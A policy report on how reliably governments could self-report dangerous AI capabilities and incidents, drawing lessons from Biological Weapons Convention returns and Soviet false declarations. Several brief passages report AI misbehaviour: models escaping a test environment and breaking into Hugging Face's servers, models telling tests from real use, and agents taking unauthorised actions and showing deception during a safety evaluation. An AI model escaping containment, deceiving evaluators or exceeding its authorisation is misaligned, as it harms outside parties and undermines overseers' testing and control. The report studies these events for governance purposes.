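# How reliable state self-reporting of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents could be

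## What governments would report about AI and how reliability is measured

In state self-reporting, a government tells other governments or an international body about activities and events under its own jurisdiction. Treaties on weapons, disease and human rights have relied on it for decades, and governments have begun to agree or propose something similar for artificial intelligence. If a state reports that its AI systems are safe, the recipients have to decide how far to believe it. If it reports nothing, they have to guess whether nothing happened, whether its officials never found out about an incident, or whether they found out and kept quiet.

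### Capabilities and incidents

The reports would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the American company OpenAI, was a frontier model in the summer of 2026. A state's list of frontier models would become outdated as developers released stronger ones.

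A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable mass harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or acting outside human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A government reporting honestly on those models would have had to say that this capability had been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

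An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that during an internal test of hacking skill, its models got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Official definitions of an incident are often narrower than this, and they differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The definitions of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the EU's AI Act start from harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mixes the two approaches. It covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk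 of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt, but it covers the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if death or bodily injury results. A foreign government would presumably want to hear of such a theft well before anyone is hurt. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules on disease outbreaks deal with this problem by listing a few diseases, such as smallpox, for which a state must report even a single case.

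So two honest governments could report different numbers of incidents for the same year. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large Western developers, warns that companies, too, interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody can compare their reports.

### Declarations and notifications

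A declaration is a scheduled self-report in which a state describes what it has or does. An AI declaration might list the developers that train frontier models on the state's territory, the dangerous capabilities that tests have found, and the safeguards in place. The closest existing equivalent is the yearly report on laboratories and biodefence under the Biological Weapons Convention, which states are meant to file whether or not anything happened that year.

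A notification is a self-report due within a set time after a triggering event. A state would send one if, for example, someone stole a model's weights or a model escaped from a test. It resembles the outbreak notice that a state sends to the World Health Organization under the International Health Regulations. Both lose value quickly because recipients need them in time to protect themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction for companies, between the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge and incident reports triggered by a specific event. The comparison is loose because the exchange is voluntary and runs in several directions, while a state makes a declaration to all the others.

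The difference matters most when a report is missing. A declaration has a due date, so anyone with a list of members can see who failed to file. A notification is due only after an incident, and outsiders can't tell a state that hid an incident from one that had none. Dangerous capabilities partly fit both forms. A capability is a standing condition, which suits a declaration, but its discovery is an event, which suits a notification. If developers release new frontier models several times a year, a yearly declaration could miss a whole generation of them.

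### Five tests of a self-report

A state can file reports every year that are inaccurate, or file an accurate report six months too late. It helps to assess accuracy and timeliness separately.

| Test | Question | What an outsider needs in order to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Which of the states that should report do so? | A list of members and a list of reports |
| Timeliness | Does the report arrive by its deadline, and soon enough to act on? | The dates of the event and of the report |
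| Completeness | Does the report cover everything it should? | Independent knowledge of what exists or what happened |
| Accuracy | Are its contents true? | Evidence that the reporting state does not control |
| Use | Does anyone read the report, question it and act on it? | Records of what the recipients asked and did |

Four of these resemble the complaints about the biological returns that *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) lists: low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, and very little analysis of what states send in. Notifications make timeliness necessary as well.

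Participation and timeliness are easy to count. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2015) covers reports under the UN Convention against Torture, which legally requires each member to submit a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. Of the 147 members in June 2011, 30 had never sent the first report, and 122 had between one and five later reports overdue.

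Completeness and accuracy are much harder to measure, because an outsider needs to know already what the report is supposed to reveal. Verification addresses this by checking a self-report against evidence that the reporting state does not control. Creamer and Simmons scored the quality of every report in their study, but they state that the score does not measure accuracy. A report scored highly if it admitted shortcomings and answered the review committee's criticisms. This is a sensible measure where nobody can check the facts, and a candid report probably deserves more trust than a boastful one. But the score does not show whether the state admitted the important shortcomings. Governments can also report on time and reveal little. Critics have complained that the United States, among others, filled its reports with long extracts from its laws and formal policies and wrote less about what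 officials did in practice.

Current assessments of AI incident reporting mostly do not apply these harder tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses six criteria to judge a country's arrangements. Four cover whether the country has, on paper, an official channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses, and a formal arrangement for passing information on. The fifth is whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024. The sixth is whether incidents in public databases have drawn an official response. This comes closest to a test of completeness, since it starts from a list that the government did not write. None of the six criteria covers whether what a government reported was true.

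Counting reports also won't show how reliable a country's reporting is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 describe a rule that requires or recommends reporting, and the other 78 confirm that no such rule exists. Most of the 27 name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Under rules like these, a country that produces many reports may have more accidents than its neighbours or may just report them more conscientiously.

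People tend to overlook whether reports are used, which affects the other four. Nobody has the formal job of compiling or summarising returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. Shearer and colleagues could not establish how much governments use the returns, and they suggest that a state has less reason to put effort into writing one if it sees no sign that anyone reads it. Readers can also be domestic. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons argue that self-reports work by informing people at home, who can then press their own government, and they found that reporting to the torture committee influenced how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. AI declarations shared confidentially between governments would not reach that domestic audience.

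### Capacity and will

When a report is missing, either the state could not produce it (capacity) or it chose not to (will). A ministry may have no staff who can judge a model's abilities, or no law may require companies to tell it anything. Or its officials may know what happened but expect that reporting it would harm trade or prestige, reveal commercial secrets or weaken a military lead.

Scholars of treaty compliance have argued for decades over why states break their commitments. A "managerial" school holds that most violations are inadvertent, because states lack the means to comply. An "enforcement" school holds that states comply when breaking the rules would harm their interests more than keeping them. A state that lacks capacity needs money, training, simple forms and perhaps shared testing tools. If a state is unwilling to report, it needs different incentives, such as milder consequences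 for reporting or inspectors or rivals who are likely to discover concealment. Applying the wrong remedy can do damage. Training helps a government that is hiding something write a more convincing false report, and penalties push a government that doesn't know whether an incident occurred into certifying that none did.

The torture reports support both schools. Creamer and Simmons (2015) found that institutional capacity and commitment to human rights each helped predict which states would report. A state was also more likely to report if its neighbours did. New democracies were less likely than stable regimes to report, but their reports tended to be better. OpenGlobalRights' *The will and the way*, by researchers who conducted a related study, argues that neither capacity nor willingness is enough alone to improve a state's compliance with human rights norms. However, governments may find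 a private company's accident easier to admit than torture, a crime they commit themselves.

The capacity explanation needs some care when applied to AI. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can afford to hire experts and run an office, but they may still not know what a private laboratory found last week. That ignorance can be deliberate, since a government that would rather not know can decline to pass a reporting law and then truthfully plead ignorance. The map of twenty jurisdictions shows that incident reporting can lag even where governments have ample administrative skill. Australia and the United Kingdom have 45 and 44 rules or recommendations on general-purpose AI in force across the areas it covers, but only two each on serious incidents. That looks more like low priority than incapacity, though it isn't evidence that either government wants to hide anything.

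Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a state that fails to report is unable or unwilling to do so. A state that refuses free help, or reports promptly on everything except what embarrasses it, is probably unwilling. The best evidence of unwillingness is proof that officials knew about an event when they kept silent, but such proof tends to surface years later, if at all.

### The reporting chain

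A notification about AI has further to travel than most, because the event usually happens inside a company. The chance that news of a serious event reaches other states in time is a product of three chances:

*R* = *d* × *g* × *s*

Here *d* is the chance that the developer detects the event, *g* is the chance that a developer that has detected it tells its government in time, and *s* is the chance that a government that has been told tells other states in time. "In time" means while the recipients can still do something useful, such as closing a security hole. Because each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding, the three can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another. Delays add up, so each day a developer spends working out what happened leaves its government one day less to act.

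Detection (*d*) requires someone to notice the event and recognise it as serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen signs of the models' behaviour weeks before the break-in and decided that the test could continue. Automated monitoring helps but misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harm never shows up on the developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon without being able to see what that person does next. Tests may also fail to reveal dangerous capabilities, because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

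Whether a developer tells the government (*g*) depends on the law and on how the developer reads it. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of California's four categories of reportable incident did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in and that it was doubtful whether the fourth did. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI did inform European regulators. Two days after the public announcement, it was unclear to reporters at The National (2026) whether OpenAI had told US federal agencies.

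Whether a government passes the news abroad (*s*) depends on its own capacity and will. A diplomatic channel, such as the one the United States and China have announced for AI incidents, directly affects only this term.

*R* can never be larger than the smallest of the three chances, since none of them exceeds one. Raising one term by a fixed amount raises *R* by that amount times the other two, so the same improvement raises *R* most when it is made to the smallest term. A hotline between capitals adds little if developers miss most incidents or keep them from their governments. Raising one term can also lower another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less in voluntary forums if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Similarly, a developer may tell its government less if it expects the government to forward everything to a rival state, so a rise in *s* could lower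 *g*.

The formula counts a prompt but false notification as a success, and it does not measure whether anyone acts on a notification. It fits badly where there is no private developer in the chain, as with a government's own military systems, or where someone abroad runs a copy of an openly released model. It also depends on an event having a date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harms of this kind, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", have no clear beginning, so nothing sets off a notification.

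The largest omission is every other way that news of an event can reach other states. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, KQED reported, and made it public without waiting for any government. Foreign testers also discover incidents. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) described a British safety evaluation in which agents running on two American companies' models took unauthorised actions online. News can also come from employee leaks, journalists' investigations and spying. The chance that other states learn of an event by any means is therefore at least *R*, and for some events much higher. How much higher also depends on the government. One with strong intelligence services or its own testing institute may hear of an incident without any official notice,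 while most others depend on the chain or the press.

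## Yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and had 189 member states by 2025. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Nobody routinely visits laboratories the way inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have added binding checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

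Members instead have a yearly return, formally called confidence-building measures (CBMs). They agreed on it in 1986, at one of the conferences that review the convention about every five years, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Biological work can easily raise suspicion because a laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine needs many of the same skills and machines as one making an anthrax weapon.

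### Six forms and a disputed duty

At the 1986 conference, states agreed on four exchanges of information, and they sent the first returns in 1987. The convention's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, reports in *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) that members expanded the system in 1991 and revised it slightly in 2011. In that revision they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, which leaves six forms.

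| Form | What a state reports | Agreed in |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories that meet very high safety standards or specialise in work directly related to the convention | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes (research on protection against biological attack) | 1991 |
| B | Disease outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | Publication of research results | 1986 |
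| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine plants | 1991 |

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form, so a country without relevant laboratories has little to write. The schedule makes Form B useless as a warning, since an outbreak in January 2025 did not have to appear in a return until April 2026.

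The 1986 text says that members "are to implement" the exchanges, and members described them at the time as "politically binding". They have disagreed ever since about whether that makes the exchanges obligatory. Shearer and colleagues found substantial support for both readings among the diplomats and experts they interviewed. Those who think returns are voluntary point out that the treaty never mentions them. Their opponents reply that members adopted the measures by consensus, so the measures have the same standing as other conference decisions, such as the one on collecting members' yearly financial contributions. The secretariat's paper takes the stricter view that every member is to file every year, even if only to say it has nothing to declare.

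Several delegations at an August 2025 meeting wanted to end the argument by making returns mandatory, according to CBW Events' daily report *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). But some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed would accept a legal duty only as part of a wider deal that included verification. For now, the secretariat sends a reminder three months before the deadline, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

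### Who files

Seventeen states filed returns in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003 and then climbed slowly. It did not pass half of the membership until 2021.

| Year | Returns | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 85 | 183 | 46% |
| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives the counts for 2023 and 2024. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, leaving out duplicate versions. The 2025 figure comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's (2025) background paper on the convention for a conference on the Middle East. With more than three months of the year left, the secretariat expected a new record.

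More states also file on time now. Daniel Feakes, who heads the secretariat, told members in August 2025 that 39 states met the April deadline in 2020 and 67 met it in 2025, according to a speech-recognition transcript published by the United Nations (2025). That is a rise from 21% of members to 35%, so about two-thirds still filed late or not at all in 2025. Sixty-three states, a third of the membership, had filed in all six years from 2020 to 2025.

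Feakes also said that the number of members that had never filed a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The 2020 figure looks slightly too high, because Shearer and colleagues count 128 states that had filed at least once by the end of that year, which leaves 55 of the 183 members at the time. The 62 probably includes countries that joined later. The number fell on either count, but 35 is still almost a fifth of the membership.

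A table in the secretariat's 2022 paper shows which states filed in each year up to 2021. Nine had filed every year: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had filed every year since 1989 and India every year since 2009. France had missed four of the 35 years. Participation is uneven across states, but nearly all those with large biodefence programmes or big biotechnology industries take part.

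Fifty-two members had never filed by then. Twenty-five of them are in Africa, 17 are small states in the Caribbean and the Pacific, counting Guyana, and three are European microstates, including the Holy See. A missing return from Tonga conceals very little, so the participation rate overstates the gap in knowledge. Other absences are more troubling. North Korea has filed once, in 1990. Iran filed in only 11 of the first 35 years but has filed regularly since. Israel never joined the convention, and Egypt and Syria signed but did not ratify it, so none of the three owes a return.

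For the same reason, a high participation rate would be poor evidence that a reporting scheme for AI was working. If 150 governments filed AI declarations but the United States and China did not, the recipients would learn almost nothing about frontier models. Filing every year does not prove that a government is honest either, since the Soviet Union filed from the first year while it ran a secret weapons programme.

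States that submit no returns may lack the capacity more than the will. Officials told Feakes that the obstacles included little technical knowledge, too few staff, too little time before the April deadline and no legal power to demand information from other ministries. In late 2024 his unit polled about 60 national contact points, the officials who prepare the returns, at a workshop in Geneva. Forty-two per cent had been involved for only one or two years, and 49% said they needed guidance or substantial help. A third spent more than two weeks preparing the return. Bhutan's delegate told the August 2025 meeting that the main obstacle for many members was a lack of lasting technical capacity, not of political will.

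I would not lean on these accounts too heavily.

Lack of capacity probably explains most of the gaps in filing in Africa and the Pacific, but Bhutan filed every year from 2017 to 2021, so a small state can evidently manage if it cares enough. Iceland, a rich country, filed three times in the early 1990s and then not again up to 2021. States find it easier to say in Geneva that they lacked staff than that they had other priorities, and the secretariat has heard very little from those that never file.

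### What the returns leave out, and who reads them

Shearer and colleagues give the fullest account of the quality of returns. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. They sorted the interviews into 73 themes and counted how often each came up. They promised not to attribute remarks, which presumably made people franker. But about half of their invitations to delegations went unanswered, 11 states declined, and 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with regular filers. The study therefore reflects the views of committed participants better than those of states that stay away. Its findings on accuracy are also based on opinion, because nobody checked the returns against the facts.

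Many interviewees worried about false or missing information. Some thought states leave out anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. If they are right, a well-informed rival learns almost nothing new from a return. Other faults are innocent and arise because governments differ over what counts as biodefence, translate key terms differently, or have nobody to check the figures before submitting them.

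A state can also complete the forms fully and still leave out important work on dangerous pathogens, because Form A concentrates on laboratories with the highest level of containment. Several interviewees pointed out that much of this work takes place in laboratories with lower levels, often at universities and companies. States also use the "nothing new to declare" box on the cover sheet in different ways, which the secretariat says makes it hard to compile accurate data.

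Outsiders can do little to fill these gaps, because most returns are closed to them. Each state chooses whether to publish its return or restrict it to other members, and about 65% of the returns received by mid-August 2025 were restricted. Members published 35 to 40% of returns between 2017 and 2021, and 31 out of 104 in 2023, so the share published has not grown along with participation. Interviewees suggested that this secrecy is not always deliberate, since some governments chose restriction years ago and never reconsidered it, and some restrict facts that they routinely disclose elsewhere.

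Member states can read every return, but few seem to. In the Geneva poll, 29% of the contact points said they never looked at other states' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and 34% sometimes did. Only 7% read them regularly, or roughly four people in a poll of about 60. These officials prepare returns and are not necessarily the ones who would study them, so a foreign ministry or an intelligence service may read more than the poll suggests. Still, in August 2025 the secretariat's website for returns had registered users from only 126 member states, so a third of members had nobody signed up to read the restricted returns there.

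The secretariat publishes only participation statistics, and language is another obstacle to using the returns. States can file in any of six languages, and one interviewee recalled an estimate that translating every return would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. The website has offered machine translation since 2024, but Shearer and colleagues note that it relies on outside software and so works only for public returns, which are a minority.

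Feakes reported that 77% of those polled saw value in discussing returns collectively. There is currently no regular procedure for asking a state what an entry means. A few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had raised questions bilaterally, but any answers went only to the delegations that asked. Some interviewees feared that a formal review would feel like an audit and drive states away.

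Compiling a return can help a state even if nobody reads it. Many delegations said that the work taught their own government which laboratories and programmes it had, and whom to call about them. This could matter more for AI than for biology, because a ministry that has to describe its country's frontier models each year must first find out about them from the companies.

### Why participation rose

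The number of returns submitted each year grew by seven between 2017 and 2020, and by 28 between 2020 and 2024. The secretariat credits the faster growth to its own outreach and to greater interest among members. Since 2022 it has run 55 training events on returns, with 1,888 participants from 145 member states. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union had paid for online sessions or tailored help in 2020 and 2021.

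Help with the first return is the most plausible part of this. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees agreed that the first return takes by far the most work, because officials have to find the right people in every ministry, whereas in later years they can update the previous text. States that start also tend to continue. Of the 128 states that had filed a first return by 2020, 88 (69%) filed in at least half of the years that followed. Without the states that have filed consistently since the early years, the proportion is still 60%. This doesn't prove that a reluctant state will keep filing if it is helped with its first return, because the states that started on their own may have been keener.

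First-time filers also explain only part of the rise. Feakes's figures imply that about 17 states filed for the first time between 2021 and 2024. Even if all 17 filed in 2024, at least 11 of the 28 extra returns must have come from states that had filed before 2020, skipped that year and later resumed.

The electronic platform probably contributed less. The secretariat introduced it in 2018 and rebuilt it in 2024, but only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 came through it. Most states still send a PDF by email.

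Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a new filer sends whatever forms it can manage and adds others later. BWPP (2023), a network of groups that monitors the convention, gives the example of a state that submits only its summary of legislation in the first year. Members had agreed to consider this approach in 2012 and 2013, well before the surge. It is sensible, but it complicates the statistics because a return with one form counts the same as a return with six. Some of the growth in participation may have come from incomplete returns, and the published totals do not show how much.

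In the same years, the COVID-19 pandemic drew attention to laboratories and outbreaks, and members held a review conference in 2022 and then began regular talks on strengthening the convention. The number of returns had also peaked in 2016, another review conference year, and dropped the year after. Germany's delegate thought that publishing the participation figures had encouraged states to file.

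The timing is consistent with the training having helped, but nobody has published a controlled comparison that could separate its effect from other causes. Such a comparison would be hard to make now, because the secretariat trains states that ask for help, which are likely to be the more willing ones, and more than three-quarters of members have already sent someone. A government designing an AI scheme could still reasonably copy the training, because it is cheap and addresses obstacles that officials themselves describe. It would do well to fund the training properly, since Feakes warned that the secretariat relies on voluntary donations for this work and that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

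### Detail against participation

One objection to requiring fuller returns is that fewer states would submit them. CBW Events notes that simpler forms might bring in more returns with less useful information, while more demanding forms might put states off. Shearer and colleagues heard the same concern repeatedly. It is understandable because, in a small country, the few officials who prepare these returns often also write the country's reports on health security and on keeping weapons from terrorists.

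To avoid adding questions, members could replace the sections on scientific papers and outbreaks with questions about research programmes. Anyone can now find papers and news of outbreaks online long before a return arrives. But interviewees warned that a country with a large research sector might find it impossible to list every laboratory below the highest level of containment.

Uninformative returns may also discourage states from filing, so more informative ones might attract more participants, but nobody has shown that this happens.

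A better argument is that the burden would fall unevenly. Tonga could answer extra questions about biodefence by ticking a box, while the United States might need weeks of work, but it has filed every year regardless. The objection is stronger for questions about legislation, which every state has to answer.

The historical counts also give the objection little support. Members added three forms and a section on biodefence in 1991. They filed 43 returns that year, then 42, 39 and 42 in the next three years, and 51 in 1995. When they trimmed the forms in 2011, the count did not jump. It was 69 that year, then 69, 65 and 72 in the next three years. This is rough evidence, because the membership was changing and the 1991 reform also introduced the "nothing to declare" boxes, which made filing easier. But the length of the forms does not seem to have been the main influence on participation.

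New questions can also fail for political reasons. Russia wants a form on military biological work that states carry out abroad. Several interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate foreign aid. One said the information would be interesting in principle, but that they could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive and the risk that someone would use the answers for disinformation. Negotiators of an AI declaration should expect similar trouble over any question that mainly embarrasses one side.

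### The working group's text

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention and gave it 60 working days over four years. Returns are one of the group's seven topics, and it decides by consensus. Its draft of August 2025 proposed a training programme, a network of states that help others with their returns, support for partial first returns and a process for reviewing the forms. The draft would also have had the secretariat compile factual information about returns. Switzerland wanted this information to cover the content of returns as well as their number. Iran objected to any use of open sources, but excluding them would rule out one of the cheapest ways of checking a return.

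In February 2026 the talks got stuck on whether the text should list members' past proposals for changing the returns. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that some delegations had already refused to list proposals for other voluntary transparency measures, and others insisted on treating both sets of proposals the same way. Russia was still pressing for its proposal in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

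A Peruvian facilitator then drafted a compromise. At lunch on 21 August, the last day of the session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time, and the group agreed on the paragraph that afternoon. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that this completed the section on returns. The agreement is provisional because, under the group's procedure, no state has to stand by any part of the report unless members adopt all of it.

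The secretariat calculated that delegations had by then agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The remainder includes some of the hardest disputes, and consensus has been fragile. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work for that meeting. The working group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. If the group adopts its report, the 2027 review conference can act on the section about returns. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if the group doesn't adopt it.

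## False biological declarations by the Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union filed its returns under the Biological Weapons Convention every year while hiding a large offensive weapons programme, which continued under Russia until at least March 1992. Iraq gave the United Nations a false biological declaration in April 1991, on the day it was due.

### What the Soviet returns admitted

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony for the US Congress, traces the illegal programme to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of earlier work. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons a few months later. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight standby plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of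 being ordered to.

Someone reading the first Soviet return would have seen little of this. The return, submitted on 13 October 1987, named five laboratories under the defence ministry, in Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk, according to Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*. Slides from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, list Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk among the ministry's weapons facilities and describe the Leningrad work as probably only defensive. A second network, of nominally civilian institutes, came to light in 1989, partly through that year's return and partly through a defector.

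In the returns it filed under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union lied mainly about purpose, claiming to have only a defensive programme. Foreign governments could use satellites to check where a facility was, but not why it was growing anthrax. An AI declaration could similarly list a state's laboratories accurately but give a false account of what they do.

The declarations did give other governments something to ask about. In July 1988 the United States asked where exactly the Sverdlovsk laboratory was. Moscow answered in August and corrected its answer in December, according to the U.S. State Department cable *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989). Moscow also asked for more information about American laboratories with defence contracts, and Washington offered a step-by-step exchange. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that some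 of the sites the United States suspected were missing from the Soviet declaration. But the United States could make that comparison only because it had a separate list of suspected sites, which few other members of the convention had.

Secrecy inside the Soviet state made an honest declaration even harder. CISSM describes layers of cover stories, with civilian work on the outside, defensive work beneath it and offensive work at the centre. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had clearance for the innermost layer. An official could therefore have collected sincere answers from nearly everyone there and still written a false declaration.

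### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

According to the National Security Archive, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials blamed illegally sold meat from animals that had eaten contaminated feed. In 1988, three of the doctors who had dealt with the outbreak travelled to the United States to support that account. In 1991, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson wrote in the newsletter of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that the Soviet government had not granted outsiders' requests to visit the city and meet survivors.

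Meselson had earlier thought the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues visited the city and worked out where the victims had been. In 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military site on 2 April 1979. Animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. Bad meat could not explain that pattern. The evidence had existed for years, but even a competent and fair-minded scientist could not collect it until the state let him in.

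Internal papers show why Moscow kept to its false account. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a high-level decision in December 1989 to keep the natural explanation. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's earlier statements that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day. Each false report had made it harder to report honestly later, because a correction meant admitting that all the earlier reports were false.

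### Defectors and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, exposed the secret programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it to British and American officials. On 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Ken Alibek, then a senior manager of the civilian network, later wrote that when he took the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true."

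The Soviet Union continued its denials anyway. In August 1990 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met his American counterpart with talking points headed *Biological weapons*, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any site the Americans had named. British and American experts made the first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

Historians differ over how much Gorbachev knew. Leitenberg is certain, based on Politburo documents, that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear until 15 May 1990, when the official overseeing the arms industry sent him a selective account. Both agree that Soviet officials lied to their own superiors. A leader's assurance is therefore weak evidence about a secret programme, even if the leader is sincere.

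Britain and the United States wanted to settle the matter quietly, so most members of the convention learned little of what Pasechnik had said. At the September 1991 review conference, the members collectively noted only that some states had "grave doubt" about compliance in certain cases, and they named no country (Third BWC Review Conference, *Final Document*, 1992).

### The 1992 admission and the trilateral visits

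Boris Yeltsin conceded in January 1992 that there had been "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned any work that violated it. Russia's declaration that year acknowledged a past offensive programme, but American officials complained that in some respects it revealed less than the Soviet declaration of 1988. In September General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of closing down the programme, told a Russian newspaper that there had never been stockpiles. In January 1993 the US government published its finding that the programme had included production, weaponization and stockpiling. Outsiders found Russia's incomplete admission almost as hard to check as the earlier false denial.

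Further defections led Britain and the United States to press for access. The resulting agreement, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), allowed visits to any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, with sampling, interviews and recording. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. Russia also promised to clarify its declaration on past programmes. A working group was to arrange reciprocal visits to military sites.

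Visitors in 1993 and 1994 found what American officials called a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", but they did not get into the military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and rules first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to visits to military sites that August, but they did not take place. The talks ended in 1996.

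CISSM blames the reciprocity clause for giving opponents in Moscow a way to stall. That seems right, though Russia probably would not have signed an agreement that opened only its own laboratories. The US–Soviet exchange of the late 1980s had also been reciprocal. The United States and China would presumably want reciprocity in any deal on AI, and each could then block visits by asking for something the other would never grant.

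### Russia's returns today

In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. State Department assesses that Russia still has an offensive programme. It calls Russia's returns since 1992 "incomplete and misleading" and notes that Russia has consistently declared "nothing new" on biodefence research while spending millions renovating the institute at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk. The department makes a similar complaint about China, which has never disclosed in its returns the offensive programme that the United States believes it once had.

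Russia rejects the charge and asserts that it has no stockpile and does no illegal work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that since Vladimir Putin came to power, senior officials have described even the Soviet programme as purely defensive, which takes back Yeltsin's admission. Russia has also made accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, in its *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations*.

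The American assessment deserves weight because the United States was right about the Soviet programme when the Soviet Union denied it. But the assessment rests partly on secret intelligence. The department also writes that Russia has never revealed any of its defence ministry sites in its returns, although the Soviet return of 1987 named five, including Zagorsk. The department may mean only returns filed since the Soviet Union dissolved.

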